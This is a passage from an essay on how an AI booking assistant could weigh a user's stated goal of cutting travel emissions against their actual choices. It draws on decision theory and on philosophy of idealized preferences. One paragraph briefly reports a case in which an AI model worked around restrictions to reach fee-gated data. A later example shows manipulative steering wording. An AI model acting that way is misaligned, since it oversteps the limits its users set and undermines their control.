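Even a user who still stands by the goal may never have agreed to spend €80 and five hours for 0.2 tonnes. Defenders can reply that people often make serious commitments without knowing what they will involve. Parents don't know what raising a child will be like, and that doesn't excuse them when it turns out to be hard. But a child has a claim on its parents, whereas someone who makes a promise to themselves can release themselves from it. Schelling gives this as one reason the law doesn't enforce such promises.

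Defenders also need to say when following the commitment becomes too expensive. On the Barcelona–London route in Greenpeace's comparison, the train cost €374 more than the flight, and hardly anyone would want an assistant to buy the train ticket because of a general remark about emissions. The commitment sets no spending limit, so the assistant has to ask the user or look at their past choices, the same evidence the commitment was supposed to outrank. The commitment can still help the assistant interpret those choices. If the user's bookings are consistent with paying anywhere from €250 to €650 to avoid a tonne of emissions, a sincere commitment to cutting emissions is a reason to assume a figure nearer the top of that range.

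A user can also endorse a goal without consenting to every way of reaching it. A user who wants lower emissions hasn't asked the assistant to hide flights from search results, or to email their boss suggesting a video call instead of a visit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its AI model Claude worked around restrictions, for example to reach data behind a fee. The cases had minimal real-world impact, but they are a reason to design assistants that never treat a broad goal as permission to override a specific limit. If the user has capped surcharges at €50, an €80 surcharge is over the cap, however strongly they feel about the climate.

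### Voicing a goal and asking for enforcement

These objections are much weaker when the user has asked the assistant to hold them to the goal. A user who says "Don't let me book flights under 600 km" has specified the means and expects to want such flights, which we can't infer from "I'd like to fly less." The savings experiment suggests that this difference matters in practice. Marketers were supposed to ask clients to set savings goals before introducing the locked account, and 508 of the 710 clients in the group offered the account didn't open one. Some may not have heard the whole pitch, but many people evidently want to save without wanting anyone to lock up their money.

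When a user has only stated a goal, the assistant can choose the train if the extra cost is trivial, but it should still book any flight the user picks. When a user has asked for a restriction, the assistant can reasonably refuse to book a flight, at least for a while, because the user wanted the restriction to stop them from booking one.

Schelling's worries about binding vows apply here. Someone who has sworn off cigarettes may learn that they are terminally ill and may as well smoke, and someone who has given up their driving licence may need to drive in an emergency. A user who has banned short flights may likewise need one to reach a hospital by evening. An assistant should make an exception for emergencies and give the user a way to lift the ban.

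A delay would help separate a change of mind from an impulse. Schelling notes that legal systems already use waiting periods and repeated readings of bills to guard against hasty decisions. If the user had to wait a day before the ban ended, a midnight whim would usually pass, but a settled change of mind would survive. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set attainable goals, reliably achieve them, and reset them. By that definition, an assistant can reduce its user's control by giving in to every impulse or by never letting the user drop a goal.

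Schelling is most troubled by the objection that other people may pressure someone into a "voluntary" restriction. For example, an employer that wants to cut its travel budget could expect staff to switch on a flight ban. Users should be able to lift the ban without telling anyone.

Users need more protection when a restriction is harder to evade. Most of the Philippine savers also took a locked coin box, and only the bank had the key. The box was easy to break, and Ashraf and colleagues describe the barrier as largely psychological. An assistant that declines to book a flight puts up a similar barrier, because the user can still buy the ticket on the airline's website. If the assistant also controls the user's bank card, the user may have no other way to pay, and a day's wait could be too long.

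## The case for following idealized preferences

Some philosophers and economists think an assistant should serve a user's idealized preference, which is what the user would want if their mistakes were corrected. They treat everything a person says and does merely as evidence of that preference, including the user's wish to cut their emissions and their hurried flight booking. Making users wait a day before they can lift their own flight ban relies on a similar idea, because it assumes they will judge better the next day.

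*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, gives a simple case. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He picks box A, but you know the diamond is in box B. If you hand him box A, you follow his decision, but he would pick box B if he knew what you know. Few people would give him the empty box and say nothing. Gabriel treats such ideal preferences as a possible target for AI, separate from instructions, intentions and revealed preferences.

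Fred's case is easy because he is wrong only about where the diamond is, so nobody has to change what he wants. A user who books a flight may similarly be wrong about its emissions. But they may also be impatient, or have a goal they would drop after thinking about it for an hour. Proposals for idealizing preferences differ mainly in how many of these problems they correct.

### Brandt, Railton, Smith and Harsanyi

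Many of these proposals are full-information accounts, which hold that what is good for you is what you would want if you knew everything relevant. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two examples of why actual wants aren't enough, since information can both remove desires and create them. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that the marriage would be miserable. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no wish to try it, though they would love it.

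Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), starts with the desires and aversions a person already has. The person then brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments. Brandt calls this process cognitive psychotherapy. It uses only facts and logic, so it excludes praise, scolding and rewards. He counts a desire as rational if it would survive the process. For example, a user who avoids trains because of one awful childhood journey might lose the aversion after thinking often enough about what trains are like now. A wish to cut emissions might also fade if the user had picked it up only to impress a friend. But this definition also counts a prejudice as rational if no amount of vivid information would shift it.

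In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines an adviser, a second Lonnie with the same psychology but with full and vivid knowledge of his condition and no errors of reasoning. This adviser would want the first Lonnie to want clear fluids, and that is what would be good for him. The adviser doesn't have to want the fluids for himself, just as an adviser who knew every train time in Europe would have no use for a timetable but would want the user to have one.

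Michael Smith's advice model also allows for the person's weaknesses. Suppose you have just lost a squash match and are so angry that if you went over to shake hands, you would hit your opponent. A fully rational version of you wouldn't be angry and would shake hands, but it would advise you to leave the court, because its advice has to suit your actual circumstances, including your temper. Similarly, a user with perfect self-control has no reason to delete an airline's app, but might advise their real self to delete it. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argues that a fully rational person needs more than full information. Their desires must also fit together in a way they could justify, and Smith expects that all fully rational people would end up agreeing about what to do in given circumstances.

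The economist John Harsanyi asked which preferences a society should count when it adds up people's welfare. He distinguished manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, from true preferences, which people would have if they had all the relevant information, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Harsanyi then excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy. Unlike the earlier conditions, this exclusion doesn't help identify what a person really wants, because a sadist can be well informed and calm. It may still be right to exclude such preferences to protect other people.

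### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed the most ambitious version of this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), as a goal for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. The AI would predict what everyone alive would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act only on wishes that converge and leave a matter alone where people's extrapolated wishes conflicted.

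This procedure corrects people's characters as well as their beliefs. A user who wishes they cared more about the climate would care more in the extrapolation, so the phrase "the people we wished we were" tends to favour the abstract commitment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) doubts that it should. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he considers someone who wants a co-worker to suffer and also wishes they didn't want that. Both are desires, and he asks why the second should win because it is about the first, as Gary Watson asked of Frankfurt. The question has more force when neither desire is vicious, as when someone wishes they minded long journeys less.

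Yudkowsky soon doubted the details. He opened the document by jokingly predicting that it would stay current until late June 2004, then added that a new insight had made it outdated after two days, though he still thought the text was "not too far" off. A commenter on the later forum post *What I think if not why* complained that he had marked the document as slightly obsolete and reported no progress since. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that the proposal was unworkable for a first general AI because the values involved are too complex to get right on the first try.

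Nobody has run the procedure, and it would be unsuited to a decision as small as buying a train ticket. But an assistant does a small part of it, for one person, when it predicts what its user would want if they were better informed. The rule about convergence is also useful for one user. If every reasonable way of improving the user's judgement would lead them to choose the train, the assistant has a much better case for booking it than if some would lead them to choose the flight.

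### Bernheim and Rangel's rule

Economists have tried to correct choices without speculating about what someone would want after years of reflection. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe each choice in two parts. One is the set of available options, $X$. The other is an "ancillary condition", $d$, which is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf, such as the order of the options or the time of day. Let $C(X,d)$ be the options that the person is willing to choose in that situation, and let $G$ be the set of situations that we judge relevant to their welfare. Then $x$ ranks above $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, under this rule:

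$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every } (X,d)\in G \text{ with } x,y\in X.$$

The rule ranks $x$ above $y$ only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. It can't rank options in a circle, so nobody can use it to lead a person through a series of "improvements" back to where they started. It also never classes an option as a mistake if the person chose it in a situation that counts. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this second property ranks more pairs of options.

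Suppose an assistant's settings page asks a general question in January: "If a train costs €80 more, takes five hours longer and saves 0.2 tonnes of CO2, should I book it or the flight?" The user picks the train. In June, the booking screen offers exactly that train, $T$, and that flight, $F$, and the user picks the flight. With $g$ for the general question and $s$ for the screen,

$$C(\{T,F\},g)=\{T\}, \qquad C(\{T,F\},s)=\{F\}.$$

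The user has chosen each option when the other was available, so if both situations count, the rule ranks neither above the other. The train ranks above the flight if we discard the booking screen, and below it if we discard the general question. The ranking therefore depends on which situation we discard, and the rule gives no criterion for choosing.

Unusually, the user in this example also chose between two priced options in advance. A user who has only said "I want to cut my travel emissions" hasn't chosen between a train and a flight. The June booking is then the only choice on record, so the flight ranks first. Under this rule, an abstract commitment therefore has no weight of its own, although it could be a reason to distrust the booking.

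Bernheim and Rangel think we should discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood their options. American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before stepping into the road, and some are killed by traffic from the right. Nobody would conclude that they wanted to be hit. Similarly, we have a reason to discard the booking if the booking screen hid the emissions figure behind a link. We would have a reason to discard the January answer if the settings page had said "somewhat slower" instead of "five hours longer". We can make both judgements without deciding how much the climate matters.

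Often, though, the user understood both questions. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a person who prefers one thing when choosing in advance and another when the moment comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice because the person was further from temptation, while others would trust the later one because the person could feel what was at stake and wasn't over-intellectualising. The choices don't settle which of them should count. Asking the person doesn't either, because they have to answer in advance, which is the kind of choice in dispute. Asking which of their answers should count raises the same problem again, and so on without end.

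Misunderstandings are also difficult to identify in practice. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of detecting choices that a well-informed helper could improve on. More than 4,000 subjects made over 74,000 decisions, many of them between lotteries. The first method tests whether people understood the task, the second identifies choices they feel unsure about, and the third checks whether the same pattern of choices appears in a similar task without risk, where there is a correct answer. The methods gave conflicting results for people who avoid risk even when little money is at stake. The comparison with riskless tasks implied that avoiding small risks was an error, while the confidence method implied that *not* avoiding them was. The test of understanding did not flag avoiding small risks as an error, but in the riskless tasks it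 missed a substantial share of choices that were objectively wrong.

Low confidence was a poor sign of error. People often reported it because they didn't know how a lottery would turn out, or because the options seemed about equally good. An assistant therefore shouldn't disregard a flight booking just because the user hesitated for two minutes before making it. The user may have been nearly indifferent between the flights, in which case choosing that one was hardly a mistake.

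Bernheim and colleagues also distinguish misunderstanding the options from having the wrong objective, and they doubt that evidence could ever prove that someone has the wrong objective. If the user knows that the train saves 0.2 tonnes, knows what it costs and still prefers to fly, no test will show that they care too little about carbon.

### Preference purification

Other economists assume that consistent preferences underlie people's inconsistent choices. Reconstructing what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning is called preference purification. For example, a doctor may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about health risks. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed using the answers to estimate how much the patient overweights losses and distorts probabilities. The doctor would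 then correct for both and choose according to the corrected preferences. An assistant could do the same when booking tickets. If it found that a red price label made the user treat an €80 surcharge as if it were €120, it could count the surcharge as €80 when choosing the next ticket.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that people often have no consistent preferences left once the distortions are removed. They cite an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked students to value a coffee mug. Students who already had the mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, but students who could choose between the mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups faced the same choice between going home with a mug and going home with cash. It seems irrational for the wording to double the mug's value, but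 we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

To show that better reasoning may not help, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. They then turn him into a SuperReasoner with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a computer's memory and knowledge of every published fact. He now knows exactly how much the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no calculation that tells him how to weigh one against the other. If there isn't, he can still take whatever is at the front without making an error. Similarly, a user who picks whichever ticket is listed first may have no hidden preference between the train and the flight. An assistant could remove the bias by shuffling the list, but the user would then choose the train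 half the time.

According to Infante and colleagues, purification treats a person as an inner rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Lost information, miscalculation and giving in to temptation come from the shell, while the agent knows what it wants. Psychologists have studied the shell in detail, but nobody has observed the agent or explained how it would form complete and consistent preferences. Slow, deliberate thinking isn't an obvious candidate for this agent. Kahneman describes it as support for fast, automatic thinking when that runs into difficulty, which is quite different from a separate decision-maker with its own preferences.

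They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When several companies sell identical electricity, a customer on a more expensive tariff is making a mistake, because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. Assistants see many similar mistakes, such as paying the higher of two prices for the same train seat, and should correct them. Cases are harder when the user has to weigh two different goods, such as saving money and cutting carbon emissions.

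Defenders of purification have replied that they never believed in an inner agent. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of the main targets of the critique, wrote a comment on it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledged in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a fuller defence. It bases purification on having attitudes that fit together, which it distinguishes from reasoning well. An economist can then describe a coherent version of someone's preferences without claiming that any part of that person's mind has worked it out.

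That seems to answer the psychological complaint, but coherence alone doesn't tell an assistant which of two conflicting choices to give up. The user from January and June would be coherent whether they always took such trains or never did. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* uses axioms to make a related point. When people's choices vary with context, economists who want to infer what is good for them have to choose between two principles: that a person's real preferences don't depend on context, or that the consumer's choices decide.

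### Can one person know all their possible lives?

Full-information accounts face a further problem, because one person may be unable to grasp all the relevant facts together. Connie Rosati and David Sobel separately raised this objection in the mid-1990s. To know what a life would be like for you, you may have to live it or at least imagine it from the inside. Sobel later gave the example of someone comparing all their possible first kisses. They would have to experience many of them, but after the first, they could no longer experience the others as someone who had never kissed anyone. The adviser could try to forget each experience before the next and then recover all the memories at the end, but it is far from clear that someone who recovered memories of hundreds of lives at once would compare them sensibly.

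Rosati was more concerned with the adviser's authority. People need particular traits and a particular outlook to appreciate some lives, so someone who could appreciate all of them would be very different from the person they were advising. It is unclear why a shy person who loves their village should defer to an adviser who has enjoyed many careers in many cities.

The objection matters little for most of what an assistant does. A user can learn whether they mind five extra hours on a train by taking the train once or twice. Sobel points out that some versions of the theory require much less than complete knowledge. Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, such as thinking that the petrol they are about to drink is gin, and David Lewis required only that they imagine the options accurately. Despite his objection, Sobel still thought in 2009 that informed-desire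 accounts were the most plausible theories of well-being available.

Uncertainty about what a user's informed self would want matters more when a decision will change the user. A user whose sister lives in Australia might ask whether to give up flying for good. Ten years after giving it up, they may have grown apart from her and be content, or they may resent the promise. An assistant that claimed to know which of these people was the user's informed self would be making it up.

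### Enoch's question about idealizing

In *Why idealize?*, David Enoch (2005) doubts that a theory based on people's desires can justify asking for full information, even if full information were possible. He compares desires to a watch. You change the battery because there is a correct time, which the watch may get wrong. If whatever the watch showed became the time, the watch couldn't be wrong, and you would have no reason to change the battery. Subjectivists about well-being hold that things are good for you because you want them. So if they say that your desires need correcting, they seem to assume that something other than your desires makes things good for you.

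Sobel reports Enoch's argument that a good theory needs a reason for idealizing desires beyond the more believable results it gives, since many theories could be made to match our verdicts. Sobel's reason is that a person with false beliefs about an option doesn't, in a sense, want that option, because they want something they have imagined. He compares idealizing to a test of which ice cream someone likes best, where the tasters clean their palates between flavours and try them in different orders. This helps people taste each flavour as it really is, and the organisers don't need to know in advance which one anybody ought to prefer. In the same way, a user who turns down a train because they wrongly think it has no tables hasn't really turned down that train.

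Enoch's rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again objects to theories that privilege some of our responses over others. Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have missed that idealization can serve very different purposes in such a theory.

Sobel's defence seems to justify informing users more easily than it justifies making them patient. It justifies telling the user about the tables, the emissions and the delays, because these are facts about the options. But an impatient user who knows exactly what the flight and the train are like wants the flight as it really is, so Sobel's reason for setting a desire aside doesn't apply. To override their impatience, the assistant would need a different argument, such as Bratman's point about regret or the user's own request for help.

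### Which ideal version should count?

Carlsmith asks how anyone could pick the right idealizing procedure. If a robot had "maximise paperclips" written into its program, we could make it cleverer and check that its goal had stayed the same. But human values are a mix of habits, feelings and beliefs. On the theories he discusses, a person's values are whatever the idealizing procedure produces, so we can't test the procedure by asking whether it preserved their values.

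In one thought experiment, you think of yourself as an altruist and learn of a novel that contains no false statements but turns most of its readers into egoists, and would change you too. You would probably call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterward you would say that it had opened your eyes. Your ideal self would seem to need to have read the book to be fully informed, but that doesn't show whether your judgment before or after reading it is right. The order in which people learn things may also matter, so two versions of you with the same complete knowledge could want different things.

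A person's own views about how to reflect may be a poor guide to choosing the procedure. Carlsmith thinks these views are often as confused as the person's other views, and that people can be wrong about them too. Someone might trust a method of reflection that would permanently lock in their present mistakes. Asking instead which procedure their *idealized* self would choose is circular, and many bad procedures would pass this test. A person brainwashed into loving paperclips would approve of the brainwashing because it led them to love paperclips.

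This objection would matter less if different procedures gave similar results. Smith expects something like this of fully rational people. Carlsmith agrees that it would be convenient but sees no guarantee of it. He suggests, more modestly, that a person's ideal selves may disagree about a great deal and still agree that spending one's life eating bricks would be a mistake. An assistant could rely on that kind of agreement. A calmer, better informed or more experienced version of the user would almost certainly still refuse a train as expensive as the one from Barcelona to London.

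For closer decisions, Carlsmith himself concludes that ideal selves are advisers whom we are free to ignore. What you would want under certain conditions is one more fact about you, and you still have to decide what to do about it. If he is right, an assistant can tell a user, "I think you'd prefer the train if you'd slept on it," but it can't treat that prediction as their decision.

### Corrections that reverse the booking

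Idealizing a user's preferences can favour either the abstract commitment or the concrete choice, because people make mistakes in both. Ignorance and temptation are familiar reasons for failing to keep a commitment, but they can also lead people to make one. A user may have promised to cut their emissions because they thought trains were nearly as fast as planes, or because everyone at dinner was promising the same. The assistant will favour the train if it corrects for the temptation that led the user to book a flight, but it may favour the flight if it corrects the user's mistaken belief about train times.

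The booking alone can involve several errors that affect the choice in opposite ways. Suppose the user would pay €700 to avoid a tonne of CO2, and the train costs €80 more and takes five hours longer. The user wrongly believes it saves only 0.1 tonnes, and they expect each extra hour to cost them €10. Each row of the table adds one correction to those above it.

| What the user now knows | Worth of the carbon saved | Cost of the train | Better choice |
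|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | €70 | €130 | Flight |
| The train saves 0.2 tonnes | €140 | €130 | Train |
| It is so crowded that each extra hour costs them €15 | €140 | €155 | Flight |
| They could work for three of the five hours, at no cost to themselves | €140 | €110 | Train |
| They could avoid the same carbon for €20 by insulating their loft | €20 | €110 | Flight |

Every correction here is factual, and none changes how much the user cares about the climate. The last one lowers the train's value to them because they can now get the same result for less. An assistant that corrected only the carbon figure would book the train. It could truthfully say that it had corrected an error, but it would have chosen the error whose correction favored the commitment. An assistant that corrected the crowding first would make the flight look even better and might never check the carbon figure.

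An assistant that corrects a user's beliefs should look for errors on both sides and put more effort into facts that could change the decision. Here that means telling the user about the crowding and the chance to work as well as the 0.2 tonnes. If it has to book without asking, it can safely fix a mistake like Fred's, where the user's aim is clear and only a fact is wrong. It has much less reason to override a booking on the grounds that a wiser user would have cared either more or less about carbon.

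## The case for working the answer out with the user

Even a fully informed user may not know whether to book the train or the flight, because they have never decided how much they would give up to emit less carbon. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in three stages. People first judge the options by separate standards, so the train is better on emissions and the flight is better on price and time. They then combine these judgements into a ranking, if they can, and finally act on it. Someone who says "I want to cut my travel emissions" has named one standard but may not have begun to combine it with the others.

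If the user hasn't settled on a carbon price, neither their old bookings nor a prediction of their idealized preference will reveal one. On the strongest version of this view, the user has to decide what the goal is worth, and the assistant should help. Their answer then has authority because they worked it out themselves, knowing what they would give up.

### Specifying a goal

In a 1990 article on conflicts between moral norms, the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed one way to do this. He suggested specifying a norm by adding clauses about when, where, how or by whom people should act on it. The added clauses must be relevant to the original norm, and whatever satisfies the new norm must also satisfy the original. People usually try instead to deduce the answer from a rule or to weigh the conflicting norms by intuition. Deduction fails when two rules give opposite answers, and intuitive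 weighing gives no reasons that anyone could check.

A user might specify "cut my travel emissions" as "take the train within Europe unless someone is waiting for me at the other end". This is still the same goal, because taking those trains cuts their emissions. "Fly, but bring a reusable cup" would not specify that goal, because the flight emits as much as before. *Specifying Specification* (Paulo, 2016) discusses the method as a way to keep ethical theories stable as people develop them and apply them to cases. A user's goal needs similar stability if they are to recognise it in a rule they arrive at months later.

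But "take the train whenever it is cheaper and faster" also passes Richardson's test, and following it requires no sacrifice from the user. Richardson replies that a good specification must also fit with the person's other norms and support them. Someone who thinks that well-off people should make sacrifices for the climate would struggle to defend such an undemanding rule, but someone without that conviction may never have meant anything more demanding.

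The bioethicist Tom Beauchamp describes a similar gap in professional ethics. In *The Nature of Applied Ethics* (2003), he argues that principles such as treating people fairly seem to need paradigm cases, data and experience to supplement them. In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms*, he adds that everyone has to use judgement when principles conflict. Specification still requires that judgement, since the user has to decide which clause to add, but it leaves the assistant with a rule for the next trip, which a one-off weighing would not.

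### Rules and cases that correct each other

Specification starts from the general goal, but particular choices can also show that the goal was wrong. Nelson Goodman made this point about logic in 1955. People give up a rule of inference if it leads to conclusions they refuse to accept, and reject a conclusion if it breaks a rule they refuse to give up. John Rawls applied the idea to justice in 1971 and called the resulting fit between principles and judgements reflective equilibrium. He counted only considered judgements, excluding those made hesitantly, when upset, or when the person stands to gain from the answer. An assistant couldn't apply that last condition, because a traveller always has something to gain or lose from a booking. But it could give less weight to a choice made in a panic at the airport.

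Suppose a user says they would pay €100 to avoid a tonne of CO2 and that they value an hour at €10. They also say they would gladly take a train that costs €30 more, takes an hour longer and saves 0.2 tonnes. At their stated price, the CO2 saving is worth €20, but the train costs them €40 once their time is included. They can raise their price to at least €200 a tonne or decide they wouldn't take the train. They might also realise that they like trains, in which case the extra hour costs them less than €10 and the gap shrinks.

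Either revision makes the user consistent, and reflective equilibrium doesn't determine which to choose. Richard Brandt, who wanted people to test their desires against vivid facts, objected that making convictions fit together may only reshuffle prejudices. His objection is serious if people use the method to discover what justice requires, but it matters less when someone is deciding how much of their own money to spend on a goal. The user may choose either consistent answer, and the assistant only needs to know which.

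### Chang on hard choices

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, offers another reason why the user may have to decide. In *Human in the Loop!*, she defines a hard choice as one between options that people can compare, although neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Each is usually better in some respects, and overall they are in the same neighbourhood of value. Her examples include choosing whether to become a physician or an architect, and whether to live in the country or the city.

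A small discount shows how this differs from equality. If the train and the flight were equally good for the user, taking €5 off the train fare would make the train better. If the user still can't say that either is better after the discount, the two weren't equal before. Chang also distinguishes hard choices from cases of uncertainty, vagueness and options that nobody can compare. She says the relation between the options always permits flipping a coin in those cases, but never in a hard choice. Other philosophers think vagueness explains the supposed hard choices. Chang's ban on coin flips also sounds excessive for train tickets, though she treats outside reasons for flipping a coin, such as saving time, as a separate matter.

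According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, a summary of a 2025 talk by Chang, people respond to hard choices by committing or drifting. Committing means putting yourself behind some feature of an option, which makes that option more valuable. Drifting means choosing an option without doing this, as when someone slides into a relationship. Two users might book the same flight to have dinner with their mothers, one because she has decided that family comes before emissions and the other because it was the easiest option. The assistant can learn something about the next trip from the first user's booking, but very little from the second's.

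Chang accepts that a machine can predict what someone would commit to, but she thinks the prediction can't replace the commitment. If she is right, the user would still have to make the commitment even if an assistant perfectly predicted their idealized preference. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), the interviewer asked whether machines that ignore hard choices would at least do well in easy cases. Chang replied with the example of parents who choose their child's career, home and spouse. Even if none of these choices is bad, the child becomes the person the parents wanted. The comparison is strained for an assistant that books one train ticket, but more convincing for one that plans someone's holidays for years and advises them on whether to take a job abroad.

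Chang wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and leave them to people. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes her team's work on hiring software that would refer a choice between two very different candidates to the hiring committee. The committee would clarify which values matter most, and its answer would also change how the software ranks later candidates. The team is also prototyping an app that takes users through the values at stake in a personal choice and asks what they might commit to. The project lasted one year and used simplified "toy" models, so it can't show that a commercial assistant would recognise hard choices reliably. A user who hesitates for two minutes may face options on a par, but they may also lack information or have paused for an unrelated reason.

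It isn't clear that the train is a hard choice, either. Travel planning is one of the narrow tasks that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had in mind when they accepted learning from choices. A user who refuses to pay €374 extra to go from Barcelona to London by train probably finds that decision easy. The decision is difficult when the costs are close to what the user might accept.

### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested a way to work out values in conversation, though for a whole population rather than one user. They asked 500 people, representative of Americans by age, sex and politics, how a chatbot should respond to one of three contentious requests. The requests came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking about the weapons the January 6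 rioters used.

Each participant first talked to an interviewer built on the language model GPT-4. If they offered a slogan, the interviewer asked what they paid attention to when making such choices, or about a time when they had lived by the value. It then wrote a "values card" listing what they paid attention to, which the participant could edit. The card left out anything that mattered only as a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for seeing an old friend, for example, cares that the place is open, but the value is the intimacy they hope it will allow. About 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who had started with a slogan like "Abortion is murder".

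GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser. A value counted as wiser if it clarified what mattered about the old one or balanced it with something else important. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the wiser one, labelled with the context, such as advising someone in distress. The finished "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm originally for ranking web pages. It scores a value higher when participants judged it wiser than values that they had in turn judged wiser than others.

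The process took a median of 15 minutes. When participants saw where their own value ranked, 89% thought its position was fair. The ranking also seemed to reflect experience that a simple vote would miss. Women who had considered an abortion stated "Informed Autonomy" more often than any other value. It rose in the ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes.

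There are reasons to be cautious about the agreement. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Testing stories that argued for the reverse change would have helped show how much. Participants were also as likely to approve values from other scenarios (38.3%) as values from their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply widely, but it could also mean that people approve of most well-written cards. At the time of the paper, nobody had shown that users would prefer a model trained on the graph.

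In the train example, the interview could help a user find out why they care about emissions, but it is less suited to finding out how much they would pay to reduce them. The €80 is instrumental, so a values card would probably leave it out, even though it may decide the trip. The majority's view of which value is wiser also doesn't settle how much this user should spend.

### Thick models of value

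Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, develop the moral graph into a broader research programme. They argue that neither preference rankings nor plain text can be used to distinguish a lasting value from a passing fad, a slogan or an addiction. They propose "thick models of value", which also record details such as why someone holds a value, which practices it belongs to and what would count as improving on it. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might find that both are ways of respecting the person they are talking to, and decide when to be blunt by considering what respect requires.

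An assistant built this way would ask a user who wants "healthy living" whether they mean enjoying physical activity or getting better blood-test results. It could ask a user who wants to cut emissions whether they care about doing their fair share or about the total amount of carbon. A user who cares about the total may be happy to keep flying and insulate their loft instead, while one who thinks in terms of fair shares may want to give up some flights even if insulation is cheaper.

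Edelman and colleagues warn that follow-up questions only defer the problem if the assistant has no account of what a value is, because it wouldn't know what to ask or when it had understood the answer. They also point out that after a long conversation, it is hard to separate what users would have said unprompted from suggestions they accepted. Their own approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations. It also requires deciding what counts as a real value, and a user might reasonably object if their assistant didn't count saving money as one.

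### Asking about the conflict

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest showing people the conflict directly. They imagine a hiring manager who says they value educational diversity but whose choices strongly favour elite universities. An AI system that learned from those choices could point out the mismatch, ask the manager why it exists, and ask whether to "update the model or their decision". This is close to reflective equilibrium, with the manager deciding whether the rule or the cases should change. Keswani and colleagues admit that there is little evidence on how best to do this, and that people may not know at first how they want to decide.

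Their question also needs to allow a third answer, that neither the rule nor the decisions need changing. That would be right if the manager chose the elite candidates because the others lacked a required licence. A user who flew because their mother was expecting them might also give that answer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning assistants with the norms of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on, rather than directly with each user's preferences. They suggest that a good assistant is aware of what it doesn't know and doesn't apply a preference from one situation to another without good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and stays agnostic about which option is best. They think existing training already partly aligns models with such norms, because the people who compare a model's answers usually judge them by standards such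 as helpfulness and truthfulness rather than by what they would want for themselves.

The assistant can use these norms to decide how to discuss the train, but not always to decide what to book. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests. If a user who cares about the climate asks for a flight, the user could appeal to their autonomy to justify the flight, and the assistant could appeal to the user's values to justify booking the train. The safer reading is that the assistant should stay agnostic when the user is there to answer.

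### Two ways to put the question

In a neutral exchange, the assistant might write, "In January you said you wanted to cut your travel emissions. For this trip, the train would save about 0.2 tonnes of CO2. It costs €80 more than the flight and takes five hours longer. Which should I book?" The user replies, "The flight. My mother's expecting me for dinner." The assistant books it and asks, "Should I do the same whenever someone is expecting you, or ask again?" The user says to ask again.

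An assistant that is steering the user might ask, "You told me you care about the planet. Do you really want to put another 0.2 tonnes of CO2 into the air, or shall I book the train?" The user writes, "Fine, the train." The carbon figure is the same, but the assistant has left out the money and the time. It has also turned a limited goal into a claim about the user's character, so that choosing the flight would mean taking back that claim. An assistant could steer the other way by calling the train "five wasted hours" and saying it will book the flight unless the user objects.

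Even the first version isn't perfectly neutral. Mentioning the January goal gives it some weight, and leaving it out would favour the flight. Experiments have repeatedly found that the way a question is asked changes people's answers, so careful wording can reduce this influence but not remove it.

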